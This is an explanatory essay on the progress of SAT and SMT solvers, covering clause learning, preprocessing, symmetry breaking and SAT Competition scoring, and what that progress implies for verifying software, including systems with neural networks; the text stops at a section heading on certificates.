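# SAT and SMT solver progress and the feasibility of logic-based verification

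## What solvers do for verification, and the comparison with Moore's law

A SAT (short for "satisfiability") solver is a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. SMT solvers extend this to formulas about numbers, arrays and other kinds of data. Most automated verification of hardware and software, meaning proof by machine that a design meets its stated requirements, relies on these solvers. Both kinds have improved greatly since the 1990s, and people often compare their progress to Moore's law, the long series of doublings in computer hardware. The comparison has encouraged hope that verification will also extend to software containing neural networks, which engineers now mostly test rather than prove correct.

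### Formulas, clauses and the SAT problem

Solvers accept formulas in a simple standard form. A variable stands for a statement that is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, x or ¬x. A clause joins literals with "or" (∨), so a single true literal makes the clause true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold at once, and one concrete formula of this kind is an instance. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, give an instance with three variables and four clauses:

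(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃), (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃), (¬x₁ ∨ x₂), (x₂ ∨ x₃)

Setting x₁ and x₂ to true and x₃ to false makes every clause true, so the instance is satisfiable. An instance that no assignment makes true is unsatisfiable. The restriction to clauses matters little, because the Tseitin transformation efficiently turns any propositional formula into clauses without changing whether it is satisfiable.

A SAT formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and no known method solves every instance in less than exponential time. In the 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates efficiently into it. A method that solved every SAT instance in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power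 of the instance's size) could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. SAT solvers succeed in practice because the formulas engineers give them, which come from circuits and programs, tend to have internal structure. Byron Cook of Amazon points out that solvers can exploit this structure, but that unstructured instances can take prohibitively long.

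### From a program to a list of clauses

Verification starts from a specification, a precise logical statement of what a system must or must not do. The engineer writes a formula that combines a description of the program with the negation of the specification. Any assignment that satisfies this formula describes a run of the program that violates the specification. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such run exists.

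Take a controller for an airlock with two doors, A and B, which must never be open together:

```
open_a = want_a
open_b = want_b and not open_a
assert not (open_a and open_b)
```

The first two lines are the program and the third is the specification. Let r and s stand for the two requests, `want_a` and `want_b`, and a and b for the two open doors. Each program line makes its left side equal to its right side, so in logic it becomes an "if and only if". The second line, for instance, makes b true exactly when s is true and a is false, which is equivalent to three implications: if b then s; if b then not a; and if s and not a, then b. Since "if X then Y" means the same as ¬X ∨ Y, each implication is one clause. The specification is that a and b are not both true, so its negation is two single-literal clauses, a and b.

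| Origin | Clause | As the solver reads it |
|---|---|---|
| `open_a = want_a` | ¬a ∨ r | `-3 1 0` |
| | a ∨ ¬r | `3 -1 0` |
| `open_b = want_b and not open_a` | ¬b ∨ s | `-4 2 0` |
| | ¬b ∨ ¬a | `-4 -3 0` |
| | b ∨ ¬s ∨ a | `4 -2 3 0` |
| negated specification | a | `3 0` |
| | b | `4 0` |

The right-hand column uses the DIMACS format, which dates from a 1993 solver competition and is still the standard. The format numbers the variables (here r, s, a and b are 1 to 4), marks negation with a minus sign and ends each clause with a zero.

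The last two clauses force a and b to be true. The clause ¬b ∨ ¬a is then false, whatever r and s are. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, so no combination of requests opens both doors. This follows without checking all sixteen assignments.

Suppose the programmer forgets the guard and writes `open_b = want_b`. Two clauses, ¬b ∨ s and b ∨ ¬s, replace the three for that line, and setting all four variables to true satisfies every clause in the list. In the program, this assignment is a counterexample in which two simultaneous requests open both doors.

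The proof covers only what the clauses state. A controller that kept both doors shut forever would pass the same check, because the specification never requires a door to open.

Real programs also use integers and loops. At the level of bits, a 32-bit integer is 32 Boolean variables, and an addition becomes the clauses of an adder circuit. In an interview published by ETAPS (2025), a federation of European conferences on software, verification researchers explain that a hardware engineer encodes an adder once, while a line such as `x = y + z` inside a loop that runs k times needs k copies of it. They recall that the resulting formulas were orders of magnitude larger than those from hardware, and that using solvers on real C code seemed out of the question at the time.

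Copying loops is part of a method called bounded model checking. *Harnessing Disruptive Innovation in Formal Verification* (Rushby, 2006) describes how the engineer picks a number of steps k, such as 20, writes out the system's behaviour for that many steps, and has the solver search them for a violation. A result of "unsatisfiable" rules out violations only within those k steps. A technique called k-induction can extend the result to runs of any length by adding a second query, which checks whether k good steps in a row could ever lead to a bad one.

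Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) reduces the need to encode everything in bits. Rushby gives the example of a formula containing two comparisons, x ≤ y and x < y + 1. The SMT solver replaces them with Boolean variables P and Q and passes the formula to a SAT solver. Suppose the SAT solver sets P to true and Q to false. A separate procedure for arithmetic then checks whether any numbers fit that assignment. None do, because the two comparisons are equivalent for whole numbers. The procedure returns a new constraint, that P and Q must agree, and the SAT solver searches again. Similar procedures exist for real numbers, arrays, text strings and fixed-width machine integers.

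In all these examples, a person wrote the rules that the system follows. A learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training instead. A trained network is a long arithmetical calculation, so an engineer can in principle write it as an SMT formula. But verifying the network also requires a specification, and there is no accepted logical definition of a pedestrian, for example, against which to check a car's camera software.

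### Moore's law and three kinds of "Moore-style" progress

In 1965, Gordon Moore reported that the number of components on a chip with the minimum cost per component was roughly doubling each year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years (Baumgartner, 2008, *Moore's Law v. Verification Complexity*). The usual modern version has the number doubling about every two years. People have since attached Moore's name to circuit speed, storage capacity, network capacity and almost every other quantity in computing that grows exponentially, though the original observation covered none of them.

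Baumgartner, a verification engineer at IBM, treats Moore's law mainly as a problem, because bigger chips are harder to verify and engineers must check tomorrow's designs on today's computers. On this account, solvers have to improve a good deal just to keep up. How much harder verification gets depends on what the extra transistors are for. A second copy of a processor core adds nothing to the work of verifying that core, but wider arithmetic can add a great deal. To verify a floating-point unit that works in double precision (64 bits), engineers split the problem into about 585 cases, each within reach of binary decision diagrams, an older technique that represents formulas as graphs. Quadruple precision required about 1,244 cases, none of which was practical.

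It is unclear who first suggested that proof tools follow something like Moore's law. Hoare and Misra (2005) gave an early version, without the name, in *Verified software*, which called for an international project to build a program verifier. They observed that since 1969, when Jim King first proposed such a verifier, machines had become a thousand times larger and a thousand times faster, and that the basic technology of automatic proof had "also made a thousand-fold advance", which was continuing. They do not say what they measured. A thousandfold gain over 36 years is equivalent to doubling about every three and a half years, but the figure looks like a round number chosen to match the hardware gains. A year later, Rushby wrote of "vast improvements" in SAT solvers over the previous five years, and his hardware comparison was to the microprocessor's displacement of the mainframe.

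Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compared gains from better algorithms with gains from better hardware in six fields, including SAT, and found that in many of them algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware. Fichte and colleagues compared the two more directly by racing old solvers on new computers against new solvers on old computers, and concluded that algorithms now matter more than hardware.

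Any such comparison depends on what is supposed to be doubling. For solvers there are at least three candidates, and they can come apart.

One measure of progress is the time the best solver needs for a fixed instance. If that time halves every d years, an instance that takes T₀ seconds today will take T₀ · 2^(−t/d) seconds after t years. This is the closest analogue of a faster chip. Progress by this measure can be very uneven, since solvers may become a thousand times faster on one instance and no faster on another.

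Competition results usually show how many instances a solver finishes before a timeout. According to Cook's article for Amazon, the winner of the 2010 SAT Competition solved about 50 instances within 1,000 seconds each, and the 2021 winner solved nearly four times as many on the same hardware and benchmarks. Such a count depends heavily on which instances are in the set. If a hundred of them need 1,100 seconds each, a solver that cuts running times by a tenth will solve all of them. If the remaining instances need a thousand times the limit, a solver twice as fast will solve no more. The count also cannot exceed the size of the set, so it cannot keep doubling on a fixed set.

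A verification engineer may care most about the largest instance a solver can handle, because that determines how big a program or chip can be verified. A faster solver need not handle much larger instances. In a family of formulas where each extra variable doubles the running time, a solver that becomes twice as fast can handle exactly one more variable in the same time. Clark Barrett, who helped develop the SMT solver CVC4, describes growth in both size and difficulty in *Formal Methods at Scale*. He writes that twenty years earlier solvers could manage "toy problems", whereas they now support full verification of processor cores. His examples show a very large change in what is feasible, but they do not establish a doubling time.

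### The argument from solver progress

The argument that connects this progress to neural networks has four premises:

1. Solvers have improved exponentially.
2. They will go on doing so.
3. Solver speed is what limits verification.
4. Engineers can specify systems with learned components, and encode them, in logic.

If all four hold, verifying systems with learned components is largely a matter of waiting for better solvers. The papers closest to this argument each rely on part of it.

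Cook, at Amazon, makes the fullest case for continued improvement. He describes a "virtuous cycle" that has formed over about thirty years. The use of automated reasoning in critical applications brings investment in the underlying tools, and better tools make further applications possible. Competitions contribute to this cycle because people working on applications submit difficult benchmarks, and solver developers improve their programs until they can solve them. In the 1990s the applications were circuits and microprocessors, in the 2000s device drivers and transport systems, and in the 2010s cryptography, networking and storage. By the time of the article, Amazon's tools were running billions of times a day, and the number was more than doubling every year.

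That last figure is the only clearly exponential quantity in the account, and it measures how much solvers are used. Cook expects solvers to improve because demand at this scale justifies work that nobody would previously have paid for, such as building solvers that spread one search over many machines in a data centre. His examples are access policies, network configurations and protocols, all written by people, so the premise about learned components does not apply to them. He also sees obstacles other than speed. Amazon had proved properties of the protocols behind some of its services, but he notes that such proofs do not necessarily apply to the code running on the servers.

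Barrett agrees that solvers have further to go, and thinks it would be "a big mistake" to regard their progress as mature. He thinks the small number of people working on solvers holds progress back, so future progress depends on funding and recruitment. He says that however fast formal tools become, more people will not adopt them unless they become easier to use. He recalls that when a student wanted to prove some simple properties of a C++ program, he had to admit that no good general-purpose tool existed for C++, then the predominant language in industry. He also reports that the best existing algorithms were at first poorly suited to neural networks, but that adapting an SMT solver to the problem produced a method that scaled orders of magnitude further than earlier ones. This is evidence that solvers can be useful for networks, but the gain came from redesign for a particular problem,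 so a general trend in solver speed would not have predicted it.

Even the early optimists gave the premise about speed only limited support. In *The Verifying Compiler* (January 2003), Tony Hoare gave eight reasons why a compiler that proves programs correct had become feasible. The sixth was "SAT checking", which he credited with a "spectacular increase in the power of proof tools". The others included experience in writing specifications, better theories of programming and market demand for trustworthy software. Two years later, Hoare and Misra praised the "fantastic improvements" in speed that annual competitions had brought, but they still expected verifying actual code to take a little more than half of their project's effort and building the tools a little less than half.

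Of the authors discussed here, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) are the most ambitious about AI. In *Provably safe systems*, one of several proposals for AI with formal safety guarantees, they argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They write that SAT solvers "do an excellent job on practical problems", but they hope mainly to use machine learning to find proofs. The trend they cite is also a count of problems solved in a fixed collection. AI systems could automatically prove 56.5 per cent of the theorems in the MetaMath library in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022.

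They do come close to the premise that search is the bottleneck, since they call formal verification "fundamentally a search problem". The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, while checking a finished proof is quick. They propose splitting the proof into parts and searching for each separately. A single proof of length 2n has about 2²ⁿ candidates, while two proofs of length n have only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ between them. With n = 20, that reduces the number of candidates from about a trillion to about two million. The saving depends on a person or an AI system finding a good place to divide the proof, which a faster search does not provide.

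Tegmark and Omohundro depart from the argument above on learned components. They expect that the verified code in powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. Networks would discover algorithms and help write programs and proofs, but the deployed systems would run ordinary code. Where a network already holds useful knowledge, other AI systems would extract it and turn it into code. People would keep control of the specifications, with AI assistance. Tegmark and Omohundro think some specifications are quite easy to write, such as the requirement that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. They leave harder ones, such as "don't drive humanity extinct", for later.

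## How a SAT solver searches, and which techniques made it faster

Whether solvers will keep improving depends partly on what improved them in the past. Nearly all modern SAT solvers use the same search method, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which took roughly its present form in 2001. Most later gains came from techniques that programmers added around it.

### Trial, propagation and backtracking

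CDCL extends DPLL, a procedure that Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published in 1962. Fichte and colleagues explain that DPLL refined an earlier algorithm by Davis and Hilary Putnam, which needed more memory. The name comes from the initials of all four surnames.

DPLL builds up an assignment one variable at a time. It picks a variable and tries a value for it, which is called a decision. It then looks for clauses in which one literal is unassigned and all the others are false. The unassigned literal must be true, so the solver sets it, which may force literals in other clauses. This process, called unit propagation, repeats until no more literals are forced. If all the literals in a clause become false, the solver has reached a conflict. It returns to its latest decision and tries the other value, or goes back one decision further if both values have failed. When no decision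 is left to reverse, the formula is unsatisfiable.

The following formula has eight variables and seven clauses.

| No. | Clause | As a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬b ∨ g | if b, then g |
| 2 | ¬c ∨ d | if c, then d |
| 3 | ¬d ∨ e | if d, then e |
| 4 | ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ f | if a and d, then f |
| 5 | ¬e ∨ ¬f | not both e and f |
| 6 | c ∨ h | if not c, then h |
| 7 | c ∨ ¬h | if not c, then not h |

Suppose the solver decides on a, b and c in that order and tries "true" first. Setting a to true forces nothing. Setting b to true forces g. Setting c to true forces d, then e and f, and clause 5 is now false. DPLL changes c to false, but then clause 6 forces h to be true and clause 7 is false. Since neither value of c works, DPLL changes b to false and tries both values of c again, which leads to the same two conflicts. DPLL has to go through four conflicts to find out that a cannot be true.

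The variable b has nothing to do with any of them. If ten such variables came between a and c, DPLL would run into both conflicts for each of their 1,024 combinations, which makes 2,048 conflicts. (The original procedure also had a shortcut for variables that occur with only one sign. The example ignores it.)

### Learning a clause from a conflict

In 1996, João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah's solver GRASP introduced a way to avoid this repetition. After a conflict, GRASP finds which assignments caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination for the rest of the search.

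To find the cause, the solver uses an implication graph. Each assigned variable is a node, and arrows run to each forced variable from the variables that forced it. At the first conflict in the example, an arrow runs from b to g, and g has no outgoing arrows. Another arrow runs from c to d, and arrows run from d to both e and f. An arrow also runs from a to f, because clause 4 forces f only when a and d are both true. The arrows from e and f meet at the conflict.

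The solver works backwards from the false clause, ¬e ∨ ¬f. Clause 4 forced f, so the solver combines the two clauses. One contains f and the other contains ¬f. Whatever the value of f, one of these two literals is false, and the rest of its clause must then contain a true literal. It follows that ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬e must hold. This step is called resolution. Clause 3 forced e, so the solver resolves again, with ¬d ∨ e, and gets:

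¬a ∨ ¬d

It stops there because only one variable left in the clause, d, got its value after the latest decision. The result is the learned clause, which follows from the original formula, so adding it cannot change the answer.

A cruder method would add the clause ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c, which forbids the three decisions together. The learned clause is better because it omits b, which was irrelevant, and has d in place of c, so it also applies when d becomes true for any other reason.

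The learned clause involves the first decision (a) and the third (through d), so the solver jumps back, cancelling the third and second decisions. Since a is still true, the new clause immediately forces d to be false. Clause 2 then makes c false, clause 6 makes h true, and clause 7 fails. Resolving clauses 6 and 7 gives a clause with a single literal, c, which must be true whatever the solver decides. So the solver cancels a as well and starts again with c true. This forces d and e to be true, the learned clause forces a to be false, and clause 5 forces f to be false. After one more decision, setting b to true, which forces g, every clause holds. The solver has met two conflicts, and it would still meet only two if it decided a thousand irrelevant variables between a and c.

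### Watched literals and the choice of variable

Most of the dates below come from *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023), which compares past competition-winning solvers on the same machines and lists what each introduced.

The next major solver after GRASP was Chaff, in 2001. Solvers at the time spent most of their running time on unit propagation. They kept a counter for each clause and updated it whenever one of the clause's literals gained or lost a value. Chaff instead watches two literals in each clause. As long as neither is false, the clause cannot force a value, so the solver can skip it.

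If the solver watches ¬d and f in clause 4, ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ f, it does not visit the clause when a becomes true. When d becomes true, the watched literal ¬d becomes false, so the solver looks for another literal to watch. It finds none because ¬a is already false, so it sets f to true. When the solver later jumps back, it can leave the watched literals as they are. This saves the most work on long clauses, which clause learning produces in large numbers.

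Chaff also changed how the solver chooses its next variable. GRASP picked the literal that occurred most often in the clauses that were not yet true, a count that changed with every assignment. Chaff's method, VSIDS (variable state independent decaying sum), gives each literal a score that rises when the literal takes part in a conflict. All scores shrink over time, so recent conflicts count most. The solver picks the literal with the highest score. This takes little computation because the scores change only at conflicts, and it keeps the search close to the part of the formula involved in recent conflicts.

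Fichte and colleagues report that this combination of clause learning and conflict-driven choice was up to a hundred times faster than any other approach on formulas from bounded model checking, which had tens of thousands of variables. MiniSat, a 2003 solver with deliberately simple code, added refinements, including a way to remove redundant literals from learned clauses.

### Simplifying the formula

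A solver can also shrink the formula before searching. The main technique is variable elimination. To remove a variable x, the solver resolves every clause that contains x with every clause that contains ¬x, keeps the results and discards the originals. In the example above, h occurs only in clauses 6 and 7. Eliminating it replaces them with the single-literal clause c, and propagation then assigns every remaining variable except b and g without a conflict.

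Davis and Putnam's algorithm from 1960 relied on elimination alone. Eliminating x from m clauses with x and n clauses with ¬x can produce m × n new ones, so the formula may become unmanageably large. SatELite, a preprocessor from 2005, therefore eliminates a variable only if the number of clauses does not increase. *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, a talk by Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), gives an example in which x occurs in two clauses and ¬x in three. Two of the six possible results contain both a variable and its negation, so they are always true and the solver can drop them, leaving four clauses in place of the original five. The talk calls this technique the "most important and most effective" preprocessing available. Some later solvers relax the limit, such as CaDiCaL, which gradually allows up to 16 extra clauses for each variable it eliminates.

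SatELite, with MiniSat as its search engine, won the 2005 competition, and many later winners used the same combination. PrecoSAT, which won in 2009, was the first winner to continue simplifying the formula during the search, which is called inprocessing. The new clauses a solver learns as it searches can make further simplifications possible. But simplification takes time away from the search, and it is hard to decide when to run each technique and for how long.

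Vivification uses the solver's own propagation to shorten clauses. Suppose the example formula also contained the clause ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ b. The solver temporarily makes its literals false, one after another. To make the first two false, it sets a and c to true, and propagation already leads to the conflict at clause 5. This conflict does not depend on making b false, so the solver can shorten the clause to ¬a ∨ ¬c. A shorter clause forces values sooner. Solvers had previously applied vivification only to the original clauses, before the search. In 2017, a version of MapleSAT also applied it to learned clauses and won that year's competition.

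The 2023 winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, used a technique that adds variables. If each of a, b and c forms a clause with each of d and e, that makes six clauses: a ∨ d, a ∨ e, b ∨ d and so on. Together they require that either a, b and c are all true or d and e are both true. With a new variable x, five clauses can express this: ¬x ∨ a, ¬x ∨ b, ¬x ∨ c, x ∨ d and x ∨ e. For two groups of ten variables, the technique reduces a hundred clauses to twenty.

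### Restarts, saved values and the deletion of clauses

An unlucky early decision can keep a solver searching a region with no solution for a very long time. In 1998 Carla Gomes and others found that the running times of search programs varied unpredictably, and occasional runs took vastly longer than the rest. They proposed adding some randomness and restarting the search. A restart cancels every decision but keeps the clauses the solver has learned. MiniSat restarts after 100 conflicts, then after another 100, then 200, 100, 100, 200, 400 and so on. *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020) proves that restarts can make the solver exponentially faster in several simplified models of CDCL.

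Restarts and long backward jumps also discard useful assignments. In the example, the jump after the first conflict cancelled b and g, although neither had helped cause it. Rsat, the 2007 winner, restarted very often but also used phase saving: it stored each variable's last value and tried that value first the next time. After a restart, the solver can therefore quickly restore its solution to any independent part of the formula it had already satisfied.

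Each learned clause adds to the work of propagation, and Gstrein, Pollitt and colleagues note in *Learn to Unlearn* that a solver gradually slows down if it keeps them all. It therefore has to guess which clauses will be useful later. The solver Glucose, which won in 2011 and 2012, ranks them by literal block distance (LBD). The solver numbers its decisions, and a variable's level is the number of the latest decision when it got its value. The LBD of a clause is the number of different levels among its variables. In the example, the learned clause ¬a ∨ ¬d has an LBD of 2, since a is at level 1 and d is at level 3. A clause with a low LBD involves only a few decisions, so it is more likely to force a value again soon. Glucose keeps such clauses and deletes many of the others. It also restarts the search when recent learned clauses have a higher LBD than the average for the run.

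In 2016 a version of MapleSAT won with an idea from Chanseok Oh, who had argued that solvers should use different policies for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. It helps to restart rarely and build up long assignments when looking for a satisfying assignment, but to restart often when proving that none exists. This went against the earlier explanation that restarts mostly helped with satisfiable formulas. Since it isn't known in advance whether a formula is satisfiable, the solver alternates between the two policies.

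CaDiCaL in 2019 and Kissat in 2020 added techniques for finding satisfying assignments, including target phases and local search. With target phases, the solver remembers the largest assignment it has reached without a conflict and steers later decisions towards it. Local search starts with a complete assignment and flips one variable at a time to reduce the number of false clauses. It cannot show that a formula is unsatisfiable, but the assignments it reaches give CDCL good values to start from. Consistent with this focus on satisfying assignments, Kissat solved 153 more satisfiable formulas than the 2019 winner but only 30 more unsatisfiable ones on a collection of 5,355 past competition instances, according to figures from Biere and colleagues.

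### Symmetry breaking

Some formulas contain the same subproblem many times under different names. Anders, Codel and Heule (2026), in *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT*, define a symmetry as a relabelling of the literals that leaves the formula unchanged. (If it sends x to y, it must also send ¬x to ¬y.) In their first example, exactly one of x, y and z must be true:

(x ∨ y ∨ z), (¬x ∨ ¬y), (¬x ∨ ¬z), (¬y ∨ ¬z)

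Replacing x with y, y with z and z with x gives the same four clauses in a different order. Suppose these clauses belong to a larger formula with the same symmetry. If x cannot be true, then neither can y or z, but an ordinary CDCL solver has to derive this separately for each variable.

Symmetry breaking adds constraints before the search so that the solver has to consider only some of the equivalent assignments. The standard example is the pigeonhole formula, which requires n + 1 pigeons to fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. The formula is obviously unsatisfiable, but a CDCL solver without symmetry reasoning needs exponentially many steps to prove this.

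The holes are interchangeable, so whichever hole pigeon 1 occupies can be called hole 1. If pigeon 2 is in a different hole, that can be called hole 2, so pigeon 2 is in hole 1 or 2. Likewise, pigeon 3 is in one of the first three holes, and so on. Orbitopal fixing, a method that Anders, Codel and Heule adapted from integer programming, expresses these restrictions as single-literal clauses. The solver can then finish the proof by propagation, without making any decisions. Pigeon 1 must be in hole 1, which leaves only hole 2 for pigeon 2, only hole 3 for pigeon 3, and eventually no hole for the last pigeon.

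Other kinds of solver have used symmetry routinely for years, but SAT solvers faced two obstacles. First, the usual approach puts all assignments in a fixed dictionary order and keeps the last one from each group of equivalent assignments. Expressing this comparison takes many extra clauses, which can slow the solver down, especially on satisfiable formulas. Second, modern solvers have to produce proof certificates, which are records of their reasoning that a separate program can check, and the usual certificate formats had no efficient way to justify an argument from symmetry.

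Satsuma is a tool that finds symmetries and adds the constraints that break them. Its original version, described in *satsuma* (Anders, Brenner and Rattan, 2024), looks for common patterns, such as a table of variables whose rows are interchangeable. This made it faster than BreakID, the previous leading tool, but it still used the dictionary order. Orbitopal fixing avoids most of the extra clauses and yields short certificates, and the preprocessing takes less than 1 per cent of the average solving time. However, it removes fewer equivalent assignments than the older method on unsatisfiable formulas.

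*Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) describes a later version that adds only clauses of one or two literals, uses them to simplify the formula, and searches again for symmetries that the simplification has exposed. This version improved CaDiCaL's PAR-2 score by 22 per cent on the 2025 competition instances and by 12 per cent on a larger historical collection. PAR-2 is the average running time, with each unsolved instance counted as twice the time limit. According to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a conference report by the research group SAtRes, the 2026 main-track winner was `satsuma-iter+kissat`, a combination of Satsuma and Kissat.

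These improvements depend heavily on how many symmetric formulas the test set contains. In their 2024 talk, Biere and colleagues suggested that some teams in the 2023 competition had submitted benchmarks that suited their own techniques, including pigeonhole problems. The smaller gain on the historical collection is therefore probably the better guide to Satsuma's effect on an arbitrary formula, though neither figure measures its value for a particular verification project.

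### Algorithms, engineering and tuning

Watched literals are almost purely an engineering improvement, since they make each step of the search faster without changing what the solver can deduce. Clause learning, variable elimination, vivification and symmetry breaking are algorithmic. They produce new facts about the formula, which on some formulas removes an exponential amount of search. VSIDS, restarts, phase saving and LBD are harder to classify, because each is an algorithmic idea but how well it works depends on settings that developers tuned on benchmarks. According to *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), the rules for choosing variables and restarting vary considerably between solvers, while propagation and learning are much the same.

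Some of the tuning is specific to competitions. The 2016 MapleSAT winner changes its rule for choosing variables after 2,500 seconds, half the time limit in recent competitions. Kissat's developers turned on vivification of the original clauses in 2020, later turned it off, and brought it back in 2023. Jamali and Mitchell (2019) observe that the rules for deleting learned clauses have become so complex that it is hard to tell what each one contributes.

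Researchers can measure each technique's contribution directly with an ablation study, removing one technique at a time and measuring the loss in performance. Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva did this with MiniSat in *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers* (2011). They collected 1,000 formulas from twelve application areas, made ten shuffled versions of each, and allowed 1,000 seconds per run.

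| Change to MiniSat | Runs solved, out of 10,000 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,068 | – |
| No restarts | 8,653 | 415 |
| Counters in place of watched literals | 8,409 | 659 |
| GRASP's selection rule in place of VSIDS | 6,932 | 2,136 |
| No clause learning or backward jumps | 4,837 | 4,231 |

Two of the three authors had written GRASP and so had a stake in clause learning, but the gap is too wide for that to explain. The table understates how much time watched literals save, because slower propagation makes a solver miss only the formulas it would otherwise have finished shortly before the time limit. The averages also combine applications with very different results. On formulas from software verification, removing restarts cut the number of solved runs from 1,006 to 754, while replacing watched literals cut it only to 937. On formulas from term rewriting, MiniSat did slightly better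 without restarts.

Some more recent techniques make little difference to how many instances a solver solves. In *Life span of SAT techniques*, Fleury and Kaufmann (2024) tested four features of CaDiCaL, including vivification and the relaxed limit on variable elimination, on competition instances from 2009 to 2023. They expected that removing any feature would reduce the number of solved instances, and that each feature would help most around the time of its invention. Neither expectation held. Switching a feature off usually changed a year's result by no more than about ten instances, in either direction. Of the 5,236 instances from all fifteen years, the default version solved 3,764 and the version without any of the four features solved 3,753. Removing only vivification raised the total to 3,776.

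Vivification may still be useful, because several other techniques in CaDiCaL do part of the same job and stayed on throughout the tests. Fleury and Kaufmann concluded that the features interact too much to be tested one at a time. This makes recent progress hard to extrapolate. Researchers can isolate the large effects of clause learning and VSIDS, but the later gains seem to come from many overlapping additions, and nobody has established how much each one adds. The code also keeps growing. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) report in *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025* that CaDiCaL grew from about 46,000 to 64,000 lines, mainly to take over techniques from Kissat.

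In *The SAT Museum*, Biere and colleagues say that explaining the jumps in performance was outside their scope, but they offer some suggestions. They link one jump, around 2006, to the arrival of preprocessing, and a later one to a combination of local search, more aggressive variable elimination and "rephasing" (resetting the saved values from time to time).

Figures in their 2024 talk cast some doubt on the first suggestion. On the 2022 competition instances, BerkMin, a strong solver from 2003, solved 77. MiniSat's 2005 version solved 135 without SatELite, and that year's combination of MiniSat and SatELite solved 148. On the 2023 instances, each of the 2005 solvers solved 110. The two may have contained slightly different versions of MiniSat, so this is not a proper ablation. Still, on these instances most of the improvement over BerkMin seems to have come from MiniSat's search, and preprocessing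 seems to have added little until later solvers made better use of it.

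## How the SAT Competition measures solvers

Most measurements of solver progress, including several in the previous section, use instances from the SAT Competition, a contest held most years alongside the field's main research conference. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) counts 17 competitions since 2002, three earlier ones in the 1990s and six smaller events under other names. The main track is for sequential solvers, which run on a single processor core, and parallel solvers have separate tracks.

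### Where the instances come from

The competitors supply many of the instances. Since 2017, each team that enters the main track has had to submit 20 instances that no earlier competition used, a rule known as "bring your own benchmarks". The SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* for 2026 add that at least ten of the 20 must be "interesting", meaning that MiniSat cannot solve them in a minute but the team's own solver can solve them in an hour. People without a solver in the contest may also submit instances.

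*SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers chose among that year's submitted instances. They received 1,260 new instances from 27 authors and first discarded those that MiniSat solved in less than ten minutes, which left 1,012. From each author they drew at random up to seven satisfiable and seven unsatisfiable instances. If an author had too few of these, the organisers filled the remaining places, up to 14, with instances whose answer nobody knew yet. This gave 308 instances, and they removed eight satisfiable ones at random to reach 300.

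The limit of 14 instances per author cut one author's submission from 393 instances and another's from 187. The organisers added 100 instances from earlier competitions to the 300 new ones, avoiding families that the new ones already covered. They chose more unsatisfiable than satisfiable instances for these 100, so that the final set of 400 had 135 of each and 130 of unknown status.

The share of new instances has since fallen. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports that 195 of that year's 400 instances were submitted that year. In 2025 the figure was 184, or 46 per cent. Another 116 had been submitted in earlier years but not used before, and 100 came from the 2022 Anniversary Track, which had reused instances from past competitions. So developers could have tested their solvers on at least a quarter of the 2025 set beforehand. The limit in both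 years was 20 instances per participant.

### Time limits and the PAR-2 score

Each solver gets 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, for each instance. The SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2 (short for penalised average runtime), the score that the previous section used for Satsuma. For N instances and a time limit of T seconds:

PAR-2 = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

Here cᵢ is the solver's time in seconds on instance i if it solved the instance within the limit, and 2T otherwise. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, an unsolved instance counts as 10,000 seconds. Lower scores are better.

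A solver can win on PAR-2 although it solves fewer instances than a rival. Suppose two invented solvers, A and B, each attempt ten instances:

| | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Instances solved | 8 | 7 |
| Time for each solved instance | 4,000 s | 100 s |
| Total for solved instances | 32,000 s | 700 s |
| Penalty for unsolved instances | 20,000 s | 30,000 s |
| PAR-2 | 5,200 | 3,070 |

Solver B wins clearly. Solver A solves one extra instance in 4,000 seconds and avoids a 10,000-second penalty, for a net saving of only 6,000 seconds, but it takes a total of 27,300 seconds longer on seven others.

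The factor of two is a convention, and a different factor can reverse the result. If each unsolved instance counted as ten times the limit, solver A would score 13,200 and solver B 15,070, so A would win. The time limit also matters. The SAT Challenge (2012) ranked solvers by the number of instances they solved within 900 seconds, and under those rules solver A would have solved nothing.

Such a reversal happened in 2020, when a version of CryptoMiniSat took third place with 248 solved instances, ahead of a version of CaDiCaL with 250, because CryptoMiniSat solved many formulas faster. Which ranking is more useful depends on the user. An engineer who can leave one hard proof running overnight would prefer solver A, but someone whose tool sends thousands of small queries a day would prefer solver B.

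A wrong answer disqualifies a solver. In 2020, the organisers disqualified six of the 64 entries for printing assignments that did not satisfy the formula. They moved another four out of the main track for invalid proofs of unsatisfiability.

### Certificates for unsatisfiable answers

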